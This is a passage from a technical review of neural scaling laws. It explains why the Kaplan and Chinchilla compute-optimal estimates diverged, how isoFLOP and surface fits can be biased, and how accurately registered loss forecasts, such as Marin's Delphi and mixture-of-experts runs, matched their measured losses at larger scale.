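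Warmup is the period at the start of a run when the learning rate rises from near zero. Kaplan's team used a 3,000-step warmup, or about 1.6 billion tokens, for models of every size. That was sometimes more than the best total amount of training for a small model on a small compute budget, so such models had to train on extra text to finish warmup. They needed little more text after that, so almost all additional compute appeared to be best used on making the model larger. Porian and colleagues instead set the number of warmup tokens equal to the number of parameters.

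The remaining problem was the batch size of about 524,000 tokens per step, at which the best small models trained for only a few hundred steps. Porian and colleagues searched for good batch sizes and learning rates on models of up to 108 million parameters, fitted power laws to the results, and used the fits to set both for larger models. The exponent on a second dataset, where they did no separate tuning, was 0.518.

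The decay that Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected made little difference, moving the exponent from 0.602 to 0.571. The final setup reached 0.497 without it.

None of this was obvious from the plot of loss against compute. In the Kaplan-like setup, poor tuning raised the losses of small models, and leaving the output layer out of the compute count understated their compute. The two errors nearly cancelled, so the curve almost coincides with the one from the tuned setup. A team could have estimated the compute frontier about right and still recommended a model about 40 times too large.

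Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced most of the gap, largely through algebra, to how parameters were counted. Kaplan's team left out the embedding parameters, which make up the table that converts each token into a list of numbers. This table grows in proportion to a model's width, while the rest of the model grows roughly as the cube of the width if depth increases in proportion. Embeddings therefore make up about half of a model with 20 million parameters but very little of one with many billions.

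Pearce and Song used Hoffmann's loss surface, with constants corrected by Besiroglu and colleagues, to generate loss curves for 20 models spanning Kaplan's range of sizes. The surface implies that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.51, but when they left embeddings out of both size and compute, the fitted exponent was 0.78. Without embeddings, the relation between compute and best size is curved on a log-log plot in that range, so a power law fitted there fails at larger sizes. They also trained five real models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters, which gave an exponent of 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without embeddings.

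The two explanations overlap but give different weight to the other faults. Pearce and Song started from Kaplan's published 0.73, which already included an adjustment for the large batches (the raw figure was 0.88), and they did not examine warmup. Porian and colleagues checked that figure by keeping Kaplan's counting method and warmup but using their own tuned settings, and they got 0.717. Counting and warmup together therefore account for nearly all of the gap that remained after Kaplan's adjustment. Their evidence on this point is stronger because their experiments used about a thousand times more compute than Pearce and Song's.

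### When the parameter count matters

Lourie and colleagues' results seem to contradict this. They counted parameters in six ways, with and without the embeddings, the output layer and the cost of attention (the operation that lets a model relate each token to earlier ones), and every count gave a reasonable scaling law. Their models were small, so the choice changed the count a lot. The output layer accounts for about 3.2 million of 3.5 million parameters in the smallest model and about 52 million of 270 million in the largest.

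But they judged each law by how well it predicted loss. Changing how parameters are counted changes each model's recorded size but not its loss, and the fitted constants can absorb much of that change. The best split between size and data is more sensitive to the count, because it depends on how quickly the size penalty falls compared with the data penalty. For Pearce and Song's five models, the exponent moved from 0.49 to 0.74 with no change in training. Li and colleagues found something similar when they refitted the runs from Porian's team. Leaving embeddings out of model size changed the law substantially, and the gap widened with scale, but leaving them out of the FLOP count had very little effect.

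Learning-rate decay barely changed the exponent for best model size, but it lowered the loss substantially, and the benefit persisted at larger budgets. When Lourie and colleagues added decay to their runs, the squared error of their loss forecasts on held-out models fell by 98%. A sweep without decay may therefore be good enough for choosing a model size but still forecast the final loss poorly.

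The formula for loss against compute was another source of disagreement. Kaplan's team fitted an exponent of 0.057 to the whole loss, while Hoffmann's surface gives 0.155 to 0.178 for a different quantity, the excess above the irreducible loss. When Pearce and Song fitted Kaplan's formula, which has no irreducible loss, to curves generated from Hoffmann's surface, they got 0.066 to 0.069. The two formulas describe nearly the same curve over the sizes that Kaplan's team trained, but they diverge at larger scale.

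### A surface fit that stopped too early

Even with good runs and a sound count, errors in fitting the curve can make the frontier wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues' surface fit, which had not converged, put the exponent relating best model size to compute between 0.454 and 0.455, an interval that excludes the results of their other two procedures. Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the surface and got 0.513 with a standard error of 0.018, which agrees with both of those results and is more than three standard errors from 0.454. Over a thousandfold increase in compute, the best model would grow about 35 times under the refitted exponent and 23 times under the original.

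A plot of prediction errors would have exposed part of the problem, because with the constants as printed, the errors did not centre on zero. 98% of the runs had a smaller fitting error under the new surface than the median run had under the old one. Restoring the digits lost to rounding removed most of this difference. The rest was hard to see in a plot, yet the old surface's optimal ratio of tokens to parameters was still far too high. As with the parameter count, a formula can predict loss tolerably and still be a poor guide to allocating compute.

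The refit also has weaknesses. The chart's colour scale limits the accuracy of each recovered loss to about 0.01. The five omitted outliers all had very little data per parameter, and their losses were up to 70% higher than those of comparable runs. The constant in front of the data term, 2,085, has a standard error of 1,293. Czech and colleagues fitted 217 of the Chinchilla runs, all below $10^{21}$ FLOP, and got an exponent of 0.567 for best model size, or 0.557 with an error measure closer to the original one. Most of the difference from 0.513 therefore probably comes from which runs they included.

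### Parabolas that miss the minimum

The isoFLOP procedure avoids a difficult search, but Czech and colleagues show that it gives biased answers even without noise. They generated losses from known surfaces at five budgets from $10^{17}$ to $10^{21}$ FLOP, with 15 models each, and compared the recommended token count at $10^{24}$ FLOP with the true optimum. They attribute the bias to unequal exponents, the width of the slice, and samples that are not centred on the minimum.

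If the size and data exponents are equal, a slice is symmetric around its minimum and a centred parabola finds it exactly. If they differ, the loss climbs faster on one side, and because a parabola is symmetric, its lowest point shifts away from the true one. The shift grows with the width of the slice. With Hoffmann's exponents of 0.34 and 0.28, a slice from half to twice the best value gave a recommendation 0.3% too low, and a slice from a sixteenth to 16 times gave one 5.1% too low. With exponents of 0.465 and 0.155, which are extreme but within the published range, the errors for the same slices were 1.7% and 23%. Because the shift is the same factor at every budget, the exponent for best model size is still correct and only the constant in front of it is wrong.

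Samples off to one side of the minimum skew the estimated best size even on a symmetric surface, because a slice resembles a parabola only near its minimum. In the toy law with both exponents equal to 0.5, the best model at $1.6 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP has 408 million parameters. If a team tested only models from 408 million to 6.5 billion parameters, doubling the size each time, the fitted parabola would put the best size at 478 million, 17% too high.

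Nobody knows where the minimum is before running the sweep, so samples are normally somewhat misplaced. If every slice is off by the same factor, again only the constant is wrong. If the misplacement grows with the budget, the exponent is wrong too, and the error grows the further the planner extrapolates. In the simulations, unequal exponents combined with this drift gave errors of up to 35%. Narrower slices reduce the error from lopsided curves but increase the error from misplaced samples, so no width eliminates both.

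Czech and colleagues judge that the published slices for Chinchilla, Llama 3 and a DeepSeek model show signs of off-centre and drifting samples. To estimate the cost, they recovered the data points from a chart in Meta's Llama 3 paper. Their parabola fit reproduced Meta's exponent of 0.537 for the best number of tokens. At the $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP that Meta used for its 405-billion-parameter model, the parabola fit gave a best token count about 60% higher than a surface fit to the same points. Because loss is flat near the best split, this difference wastes only 6.5% of the compute, worth about \$1.4 million (90% interval \$412,000 to \$2.9 million).

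That estimate assumes the surface fit is correct, and no one trained a second 405-billion-parameter model to check. It is also weak evidence about the effect of lopsidedness, because Llama 3's exponents are almost equal. In a simulation with Llama 3's surface, a narrow slice and drifting samples, the waste was only 0.2%, so the real sweep must have had larger flaws than the simulated one. Czech and colleagues found evidence that supports this. The two methods nearly agreed after they removed points far from each slice's centre and whole budgets whose curves were too flat to show a clear minimum. The same cleaning on Chinchilla's data, at Chinchilla's own budget, cut the estimated waste from 37.9% to 12.5%.

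They propose replacing it with the surface fit that searches only over the two exponents, called variable projection with non-negative least squares (VPNLS). The smaller search removes the main numerical difficulty. When a program searches over all five numbers, the fitting error can be hundreds of billions of times more sensitive to a change in one direction than in another, so the program may stop while some constants are still far off. With two numbers, the ratio in their example was about 11.

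On simulated noisy sweeps with unequal exponents and drifting samples, the worst error in the exponent for best model size was 716% for parabolas, 296% for a surface fit started from one random point, 44% for the procedure of Hoffmann and colleagues and 34% for VPNLS. The last two were about equally accurate in a typical case, so a team that already runs the Hoffmann procedure correctly gains mostly convenience from switching to VPNLS. The surface fits also needed less data. Even on symmetric, centred slices, the parabola estimates had about eight times the variance. These comparisons favour surface fits, however, because the simulated losses came from the same additive formula that those fits assume. Real losses may not follow that formula, which *Skaling* disputes.

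### What to check in a published frontier

Many papers leave out the information readers need to find such errors. Li and colleagues surveyed 51 papers, 45 of which fitted a law, and counted how many reported each part of the work.

| Reported in the paper | Papers out of 51 | What a reader can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Training setup | 40 | Whether the team tuned each model size |
| Definitions of the variables | 36 | Which parameters count towards model size |
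| Evaluation | 29 | Which runs and saved copies supplied the losses |
| Curve fitting | 28 | The error measure and the starting points of the search |
| Analysis code | 19 | Whether the search reached the best fit |
| Scores or saved models | 17 | Whether another method gives the same frontier |

A longer checklist has been proposed for authors, and readers can use it too. It covers how many models the team trained and at which sizes, whether the hyperparameters changed with scale, whether any text was repeated during training, whether the team dropped outliers, and how it tested the scaling law.

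The range of tokens per parameter tested in a sweep can shift the fitted optimum. Li and colleagues refitted their data using only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter, then only runs with at least 22. Above $10^{22}$ FLOP, the fitted optimum fell below 18 in the first case and above 22 in the second. A recommended split near the edge of the tested range may therefore reflect the range more than the models. A reader can check for this on a plot of isoFLOP slices by looking for points on both sides of every minimum, especially at the largest budget.

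Frontiers estimated from small models need a closer check of the tuning. Li and colleagues saw a major shift in the recommended split when they removed every model above about 100 million parameters, and only 13 of the 51 papers had trained a model with more than 2 billion. Lourie and colleagues got good loss forecasts from models of 34 million parameters or fewer, but only after trying hundreds of hyperparameter combinations per size. A frontier from small models is more believable if the paper reports how many combinations were tried at each size, and if the best results stop improving as that number grows.

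A reader who has the losses can refit them with a different procedure and compare the recommended model sizes. Czech and colleagues found the gap in Llama 3's data this way.

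## How accurate have forecasts of loss at larger scale been?

The most direct check on a fitted frontier is to train a model larger than any in the fit and compare its loss with the forecast. Few teams have published such a check, and most of the detailed ones date from 2026. The best language-model forecasts came within 1% of the measured loss at 10 to 300 times the compute of the largest fitted run. Forecasts that fitted a different formula to the same kind of data have missed by 5% or more.

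GPT-4 is the best-known early example. In its 2023 technical report, OpenAI fitted a power law with an irreducible loss to models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The curve passed very close to GPT-4's final loss on an internal codebase that was not in the training data. OpenAI published the result as a chart and gave compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so outsiders can see that the match was good but cannot repeat the fit or tell how many other forecasts the company had made.

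Samir Gadre and colleagues tested a harder case in 2024, a model trained on far more text than the compute-optimal amount. Developers overtrain because a small model trained on a lot of text is cheaper to use. From small runs using $2.4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, they extrapolated to a run with about 300 times as much compute, which trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 900 billion tokens, or about 640 tokens per parameter. They accurately forecast its loss on held-out web text.

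### Delphi

Marin is a project that develops language models in public, with open code, data and training logs. Researchers at Stanford started it in 2024, and a non-profit, Open Athena, now employs its engineers. *About Delphi*, the release page for the largest model in Marin's Delphi suite, describes the suite's three parts: a recipe that turns a compute budget into a model configuration, a set of models trained by that recipe with $3 \times 10^{18}$ to $10^{23}$ FLOP, and a scaling law that predicts the larger models from the smaller ones.

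The recipe keeps small and large runs alike in most respects. All the models share one design and nearly the same proportions. The 6.7-billion-parameter model represents each token with 3,328 numbers and has 33 layers, a ratio of 101, compared with 105 for the 25-billion-parameter model. Every run uses the same mixture of web pages, code and mathematical text. The learning rate rises over the first 10% of training and falls to zero over the last 20%.

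The recipe also sets the learning rate by formula. One factor in the formula is proportional to $T^{-0.3}$, where $T$ is the number of training tokens, so a run ten times as long trains at half the rate. The largest Delphi run had 628 billion tokens against a reference length of 2.5 billion, so this factor alone cut its learning rate to 19% of the reference value. The optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters, keeps each weight matrix at its initial overall size, so weight decay is unnecessary and doesn't have to be tuned.

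Tuning small models worse than large ones changes the shape of the fitted frontier, and so changes the forecast. A formula for the learning rate can keep models of all sizes about equally well tuned, but only if the formula holds at larger scale. Marin's forecast therefore depended on extrapolating both the loss and the learning rate.

The small runs fall into groups of equal compute, from $3 \times 10^{18}$ to $3 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP. Some split their compute between parameters and tokens in a way that is far from the best. The 6.7-billion-parameter model, for example, trained on only 7 billion tokens, about one per parameter. The team then trained models at the estimated best split for $10^{21}$, $10^{22}$ and $10^{23}$ FLOP, using several random seeds, and left these runs out of the fit. The largest model had 25.0 billion parameters and trained on about 25 tokens per parameter.

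Marin's largest run was about 330 times the scale of the largest of its small runs, a factor Marin rounds to 300. Marin registered its forecast in advance, and the run's final loss came within 0.2% of it. At this scale, however, a small change in loss can correspond to a much larger change in compute.

Choshen and colleagues found that repeated runs of one design can differ by 3.5%, well above this error. Either a fixed recipe makes runs much more repeatable than that, or Marin was somewhat lucky. The repeated runs at the held-out budgets can help show which is true, since no forecaster can expect an average error smaller than the spread between identical runs.

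Hall (2026) reports in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that the Delphi laws predicted the loss of models 300 times larger to within 0.2%, but the evidence at that scale is a single run.

*Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, a web page about continued training of the Delphi models on mathematical text, lets readers explore how much such a forecast depends on the small runs. It fits the usual curve of loss against compute to final losses from $3 \times 10^{18}$ to $3 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP and compares the curve with results at $10^{21}$ and $10^{22}$. Lowering the largest budget in the fit makes the forecasts worse, and eventually the fit collapses. The page can also fit a straight line on logarithmic axes, which has no irreducible loss and so forecasts too low a loss at very large compute.

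### The mixture-of-experts forecasts

Delphi's models are dense, so they use every parameter to process every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token through a few of many parallel blocks, and only the parameters active for that token count towards compute. In spring 2026, Marin trained a mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active, on a trillion tokens. The $6ND$ rule, with $N$ as the number of active parameters, gives about $10^{23}$ FLOP, the same as the largest Delphi run.

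The Delphi curve would have been far too pessimistic for this model. Hall reports a theoretical speedup of 6.7 times over the dense recipe, or 3.6 times on the chips Marin used. A recipe change that large requires a new forecast.

*Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) gives the forecast loss as 2.252. The final loss was lower but, according to Hall, within 1% of the forecast, which puts it between about 2.23 and 2.252.

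A loss below the forecast is still a forecast error, even though it is good for the people who want the model. If only losses above the forecast counted as misses, a forecaster could succeed every time by forecasting a high enough loss, such as 3.0 in this case.

Pessimistic forecasts can also lead a team to choose the worse recipe. Suppose the run ended at a loss of 2.235, and the team had been comparing this recipe with a rival correctly forecast to reach 2.245. A team relying on the forecasts alone would have chosen the rival, because this recipe's forecast was higher. A curve that is too high at $10^{23}$ FLOP will probably be too high at $10^{24}$ as well.

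Marin's next model, Snowball, has 67 billion parameters, 2 billion of them active, and trained on 10 trillion tokens with about $1.2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. That is about 5,000 tokens per active parameter, compared with about 60 for the 129-billion-parameter model. Dial (2026), in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*, reports that both models ended within 1% of their loss targets and that neither run had a loss spike (a sudden jump in loss). The two final losses are not comparable because Snowball's data contained more code, which is easier to predict than ordinary text.

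Marin used runs 300 times smaller to forecast the Paloma score of its largest run so far. Paloma is a standard benchmark of how well a model predicts text. The large model has 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, and trained on 18 trillion tokens. By the $6ND$ rule, that is about $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, which puts the small runs near $8 \times 10^{21}$, well above the whole Delphi fit.

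This run is a less clean test than Delphi. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes the forecast as a lower bound on performance, because the team intended to improve the model while it trained. In early September, a couple of weeks after the start, Hall wrote that the run was following the predictions. By the time training ended on 5 November, the team had changed the data mixture twice and lengthened the text the model reads at once twice, from about 4,000 tokens to 16,000 and then 65,000. Any gap between the forecast and the final score therefore combines the error in the curve with the effects of these changes. A lower bound is also easier to satisfy than a central forecast, because any result above it is consistent with it.

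### Forecasts for jets and tables

Uslu, Nachman and Ré (2026), in *Predict before you train*, made forecasts for several particle-physics runs at once. In a collider, a fast quark or gluon turns into a narrow spray of particles called a jet, and physicists want to know what produced it. They trained transformers, the usual design for language models, to sort jets into 210 classes. They used ten compute budgets, the largest $3 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP, and 136 combinations of budget and model size. For each combination, they tried several learning rates and random seeds and kept the best run.

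They fitted Hoffmann and colleagues' additive surface to these 136 points and then trained five larger models.

| Parameters | Compute (FLOP) | Extrapolation factor | Forecast loss | Measured loss | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | $1.4 \times 10^{19}$ | 5 | 0.7807 | 0.7859 | −0.66% |
| 35 million | $3.0 \times 10^{19}$ | 10 | 0.7732 | 0.7706 | +0.34% |
| 67 million | $5.7 \times 10^{19}$ | 19 | 0.7678 | 0.7675 | +0.04% |
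| 126 million | $1.1 \times 10^{20}$ | 37 | 0.7633 | 0.7634 | −0.02% |
| 397 million | $3.4 \times 10^{20}$ | 113 | 0.7567 | 0.7583 | −0.22% |

The mean absolute error was 0.26%. The largest error, 0.66%, was for the model closest to the fitted range, so errors did not grow with extrapolation over the distance tested.

These percentages look better than they are, because measured loss fell by only 3.5% from the smallest to the largest of the five models, even though compute rose 24-fold. Guessing 0.769, their true average loss, for all five would have given a mean error of about 0.9%. The surface cut that error by a little over two-thirds, to 0.26%, but the same error would be a much stronger result where loss falls quickly.

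The five models also tested only part of the surface. All trained on about 2.8 passes over the same billion jets, so they differed in size but hardly in data. With the published constants, the data term contributes about 0.735 to each forecast, while the size term falls from 0.047 to 0.023. The test therefore shows that the data term remained accurate from less than one pass over the corpus to nearly three, and that the small size term shrank at about the right rate.

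Uslu and colleagues scored models by their training loss. The fitted runs saw each jet at most once, so their training loss measures performance on new examples. The five larger models saw most jets nearly three times, and any memorisation would have lowered their measured loss a little.

Results were more mixed for models of tabular data. Hog and colleagues fitted their frontier to budgets up to $10^{16}$ FLOP, then compared the curve with the best results at four larger budgets, up to $10^{17}$ FLOP. They scored the same family of models in three ways.

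| Measure | Forecast at $10^{17}$ FLOP | Best observed | Mean absolute error over four budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on synthetic tables | 0.769 | 0.770 | 0.001 |
| Loss on real tables | 0.289 | 0.309 | 0.011 |
| ROC AUC on real tables | 0.873 | 0.877 | 0.004 |

The forecast for synthetic tables was almost exact. For loss on real tables, the forecast was 6.5% too low, even though the extrapolation factor was only 10 and the fitted curve explained 98.6% of the variation in the points used to fit it. The forecast for ROC AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, was 0.004 too low. That is 0.5% of the score, but about 3% of the remaining distance to a perfect score of 1.

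One problem with real tables is that a frontier consists of the best of many runs, and when a team picks those runs on only a few datasets, some of them were just lucky on those datasets. Hog and colleagues measured this effect by setting aside one of their 21 real datasets, choosing the best runs on a random selection of the others, and scoring those runs on the dataset they had set aside. Runs chosen on few datasets did noticeably worse on the new one. The gap shrank to the size of the curve's ordinary fitting error once the selection included 8 datasets for loss and 20 for ROC AUC. A curve can therefore fit its frontier closely and still overstate how well a model will do on new tables.

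Uneven search effort may also have contributed. The team trained far more models at the smallest budget than at the largest, where it trained only 45. The best of 45 runs is probably further from the best result possible at its budget than the best of several thousand, which would make any forecast look too optimistic at the largest budget. This could explain the error for loss on real tables, but not the one for ROC AUC.

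### One curve or a whole surface

A forecaster can fit a single compute curve to runs that share one ratio of tokens to parameters, or fit a surface to runs at many ratios. The curve is simpler, and DeepSeek has used one to project the loss of its large runs. *Skaling*, from researchers at Meta, compares the two approaches on the largest set of held-out runs in this literature.

The researchers took 14 groups of runs from a 404-run sweep. Runs in the same group had the same number of tokens per parameter, which ranged from 1.8 to 158 across the groups. The researchers held out the 8 runs with the most compute in each group, 112 in all, and fitted each surface once to the remaining runs from all the groups together. They also fitted a separate curve, $L_0 + AC^{-\alpha}$, to the remaining runs in each group. The table gives the mean error on the held-out runs.

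| Fit | 1.8–7 tokens per parameter | 10–40 | 56–158 | All 112 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate curve for each ratio | 1.32% | 0.77% | 0.86% | 0.99% |
| Additive surface | 1.52% | 3.47% | 1.94% | 2.34% |
| Farseer (nine fitted numbers) | 0.46% | 1.20% | 0.73% | 0.80% |
| Free coupling (six fitted numbers) | 0.45% | 0.88% | 0.42% | 0.60% |

Over all 112 runs, the additive surface's error was 3.9 times that of the coupled surface. The separate curves were more accurate than the additive surface at every ratio, but they were more accurate than the coupled surface only in the middle band, by 0.11 percentage points. That difference is smaller than the variation between ratios within the band.

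The plain curve does well because, along one ratio, it only has to describe how loss falls with compute, not how model size and data interact. But it needs a separate fit for each ratio, so covering all 14 took 42 fitted parameters. The coupled surface used six and was still more accurate overall, because it was fitted to the low-compute runs at every ratio at once.

For a team that has already settled on a ratio near the best one, a single curve forecasts loss about as accurately as any available method. But the curve contains no information about other ratios, so the team can't use it to check whether its ratio is a good one or will remain good as budgets grow. On this sweep, *Skaling* estimates from the slopes of the measured losses that the best number of tokens per parameter falls roughly as $C^{-0.14}$. If 20 tokens per parameter were best at one budget, about 8 would be best at a thousand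 times that budget. The curve for 20 would still correctly forecast the loss of runs at 20, but a run at about 8 would reach a lower loss with the same compute.

Recommendations for the split can come only from the fitted surface, and the two surfaces disagree. On the same sweep, the best ratio rises slightly with compute under the additive formula, as $C^{0.03}$, but falls as $C^{-0.11}$ under the coupled formula. At ten times the compute of the largest runs, the two recommendations differ by a factor of about ten. The slope estimates agree with the coupled surface, but when the coupled formula is fitted to a second sweep of 134 runs, which the Meta team trained itself, the best ratio rises instead. A surface that predicts loss to within 1% may therefore still be unreliable for choosing the split. Training large models at both recommended splits would settle the disagreement.

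The particle-physics fit has the same weakness. It forecast five losses accurately, but it estimated that the best model for the full set of jets has 100,000 parameters or fewer, which is smaller than any model in the sweep. The five larger models had 160 to 4,000 times as many parameters as that, so their losses don't test the estimate.

Equal-compute slices, which Marin used for Delphi, offer a compromise, since they give a best split as well as a compute curve.

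Forecasts for runs beyond the edge of a sweep were less consistent. *Skaling* tested seven runs, with up to 25 billion parameters and 453 billion tokens, beyond the grid of 302 runs used for the fit. The coupled and additive surfaces had nearly the same mean error, at 2.31% and 2.46%. Oddly, the coupled surface did better, at 1.51%, when the researchers fitted it to a selection of runs with a tenth of the compute. With only seven test runs, chance could account for much of this.

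For the second sweep, the coupled formula had a mean error of 0.70% and the additive formula 5.17% on three runs at about $10^{22}$ FLOP, ten times the compute of the sweep's largest run. The additive formula had explained 99.2% of the variation in loss within the sweep. When the team fitted both formulas to the selection of runs that used less compute, the errors were 1.15% and 14.63%.

A formula that is more accurate on one dataset may be no more accurate on another. On the original Chinchilla runs and on a related sweep for code, the fitted coupling was weak, and the two formulas were about equally accurate.

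### What the record leaves out

Published forecasts are probably more accurate than typical ones. A company that misses badly on an expensive run has little reason to publish the miss, and most developers publish neither their forecasts nor their final losses. The registered forecasts for large language models described here all come from one project. Three of its runs ended within 1% of their forecasts, but three runs are a small sample. If each forecast had the same independent chance of missing by more than 1%, three successes would rule out only miss rates above 63%, at 95% confidence.

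The record is also biased towards predictable recipes. Marin chose its designs partly for how well they would extrapolate. Dial argues that a registered forecast is meaningful only if the team has tuned the forecast and launches an architecture that it trusts to scale predictably. The two earlier mixture-of-experts runs had been stable, so any design for the 535-billion-parameter model that departed far from theirs needed a larger advantage to justify the risk. This is sensible engineering, but the measured errors therefore apply to conservative choices, and there is much less evidence about how a new architecture will behave at 300 times the compute.

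Marin's team trained an earlier 32-billion-parameter model with guessed hyperparameters rather than a tested recipe. The run developed loss spikes, and the engineers had to change the architecture partway through to finish it. A curve fitted to smooth small runs cannot represent such an event.

Problems of this kind can go unnoticed in small runs. Before launching the 535-billion-parameter model, Dial's team tried a version of its optimiser on the token embedding table. At the planned learning rate, the largest spike in update size was about 6 times the median, which looked harmless. At 1.2 times that rate it was about 60 times the median, and at 1.4 times the rate it was about 700 times. The team removed the change. The loss at the planned rate gave little sign of how close the run was to instability, so a forecast based on loss alone would have missed the danger.

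Many of the tests came after the results were known, so the held-out runs could have influenced the researchers' choice of formula. The *Skaling* team had the losses of all 404 runs, including the 112 held out, and proposed a new surface because of the additive surface's errors across the sweep. Gadre and colleagues also trained their large models within the same study. Uslu and colleagues ran a stronger test by training their five models after the fit, though they did not have to commit to a forecast in public. Public registration also lets outsiders count the forecasts, including any that fail.

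In the table, the extrapolation factor is the compute of the largest forecast run divided by that of the largest run in the fit, or by the small runs' compute where a team reports only that. Errors are relative to measured loss, and a given percentage means more where loss falls quickly with compute.

| Forecast | Compute range of the fit (FLOP) | Extrapolation factor | Kind of test | Error in loss |
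|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Up to a thousandth of GPT-4's | 1,000 or more | One run | Small, shown only on a chart |
| Gadre and colleagues, overtrained model | $2.4 \times 10^{19}$ | About 300 | One held-out run | Described as accurate |
| Delphi, 25 billion parameters | $3 \times 10^{18}$ to $3 \times 10^{20}$ | About 300 | One registered run | Within 0.2% |
| Marin, 129 billion parameters | Smaller runs | — | One registered run | Under the forecast of 2.252 by less than 1% |
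| Snowball | Smaller runs | — | One run with a loss target | Within 1% |
| *Skaling*, fixed ratios | Cheaper runs of a sweep reaching $4.1 \times 10^{21}$ | Within the sweep | 112 held-out runs | Mean 0.60% (coupled), 2.34% (additive), 0.99% (separate curves) |
| *Skaling*, second sweep | Up to about $10^{21}$ | About 10 | Three held-out runs | Mean 0.70% (coupled), 5.17% (additive) |
| Uslu and colleagues, jets | Up to $3 \times 10^{18}$ | 5 to 113 | Five runs trained after the fit | Mean 0.26%, maximum 0.66% |
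| Hog and colleagues, synthetic tables | Up to $10^{16}$ | 10 | 45 runs trained after the fit | 0.1% |
| Hog and colleagues, real tables | Up to $10^{16}$ | 10 | The same 45 runs | 6.5% |

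## Why do errors grow with distance, and what does an error cost?

Forecasts get worse with distance mainly because extending a fitted curve magnifies small errors in the runs it was fitted to. How much it magnifies them depends on how much compute each run used and on whether the forecaster knows the irreducible loss or has to estimate it. A small error in loss can correspond to a large difference in compute, so a loss forecast accurate to 1% may still be a poor basis for choosing a budget.

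### A forecast is a weighted sum of the runs

Suppose the forecaster knows the irreducible loss and subtracts it from every measured loss. On logarithmic axes, excess loss against compute is then a straight line. Lourie and colleagues use the standard algebra of linear regression to show how each run affects the forecast. Let $u_j$ be the logarithm of run $j$'s compute, $y_j$ the logarithm of its excess loss, $K$ the number of runs and $\bar u$ the average of the $u_j$. The forecast at a new point $u_\star$ is

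$$\hat y(u_\star) = \sum_{j=1}^{K} h_j\,y_j, \qquad h_j = \frac{1}{K} + \frac{(u_\star - \bar u)(u_j - \bar u)}{\sum_k (u_k - \bar u)^2}.$$

The weight $h_j$ is the run's leverage. If the logarithm of a run's excess loss is off by some amount, the forecast is off by $h_j$ times that amount.

The table gives the weights for three runs at 1, 16 and 256 units of compute, where a unit is $10^{18}$ FLOP. The last column gives the forecast's typical error as a multiple of a single run's typical error, assuming that the runs' errors are random, independent and of the same typical size.

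| Compute of forecast (units) | Weight of run at 1 | Weight of run at 16 | Weight of run at 256 | Error multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.6 |
| 4,096 | −0.67 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 1.5 |
| 65,536 | −1.17 | 0.33 | 1.83 | 2.2 |
| 1,048,576 | −1.67 | 0.33 | 2.33 | 2.9 |

In the middle of the range, the forecast averages the runs and is more reliable than any one of them. Further out, the weights of the end runs change in proportion to the logarithmic distance from the centre, while the middle run's weight stays at a third. The largest run then has the most influence on the forecast. The smallest run has a negative weight, so if its loss is too high, the forecast is too low.

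A given error in loss also matters most at the top of the range, where the run with the largest weight is. On the toy law, whose irreducible loss is 1.8, an error of 0.01 is 1% of the excess loss at 1 unit and 4% at 256 units.

Distance matters only relative to the width of the fitted range, so widely separated runs make better forecasts. For a forecast at 256 units, four runs at 1, 4, 16 and 64 units give an error multiplier of 1.2, while two runs at 1 unit and two at 64 give just under 1. Lourie and colleagues expect a few well-separated model sizes to be far more informative than many nearby ones. But runs at only two budgets can't be used to check whether the line is straight or to estimate the irreducible loss.

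Zhao and Ren draw the resulting uncertainty in excess loss as a band that widens with logarithmic distance from the small runs, assuming the irreducible loss is known. The error in the loss itself can shrink with distance, but only if the irreducible loss is right. If the run at 256 units comes out 0.01 too high on the toy law, the forecast is 0.007 too high at 4,096 units and 0.005 too high at 65,536, even though the error grows from 5% to 7% of the excess loss. This may partly explain why the errors in the particle-physics forecasts did not grow with distance.

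### The irreducible loss is the weak point

Forecasters almost never know the irreducible loss, and quite different values can fit the same runs. The toy law gives losses of 2.80 at 1 unit and 2.30 at 16. A curve with an irreducible loss of 1.7 passes through both points if its exponent is 0.22 instead of 0.25, and so does a curve with an irreducible loss of 1.9 and an exponent of 0.29.

| Compute (units) | True loss (irreducible loss 1.8) | Forecast with 1.7 | Forecast with 1.9 |
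|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.80 | 2.80 | 2.80 |
| 16 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| 256 | 2.05 | 2.03 | 2.08 |
| 4,096 | 1.93 | 1.88 | 1.98 |
| 65,536 | 1.86 | 1.80 | 1.94 |

At 256 units, the two wrong curves are each within about 0.03 of the true loss. At 65,536 units they are 0.14 apart, and the lower one gives a loss of 1.797, which is below the true irreducible loss and so unreachable with any amount of compute.

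A third run narrows the choice, but it has to be measured accurately. For three runs spaced by equal factors of compute, the curve through losses $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_3$ has irreducible loss

$$L_0 = \frac{L_1 L_3 - L_2^2}{L_1 + L_3 - 2L_2}.$$

With losses of 2.80, 2.30 and 2.05, this gives an estimated irreducible loss of 1.80. If the largest run had ended at 2.06, the estimate would be 1.84, and if it had ended at 2.04, 1.76. An error of 0.01 in the largest run now moves the forecast by 0.020 at 4,096 units and 0.027 at 65,536, three times and six times as much as when the forecaster knows the irreducible loss. The middle run now matters too, because an error of 0.01 there shifts the estimated irreducible loss by about 0.04 in the opposite direction.

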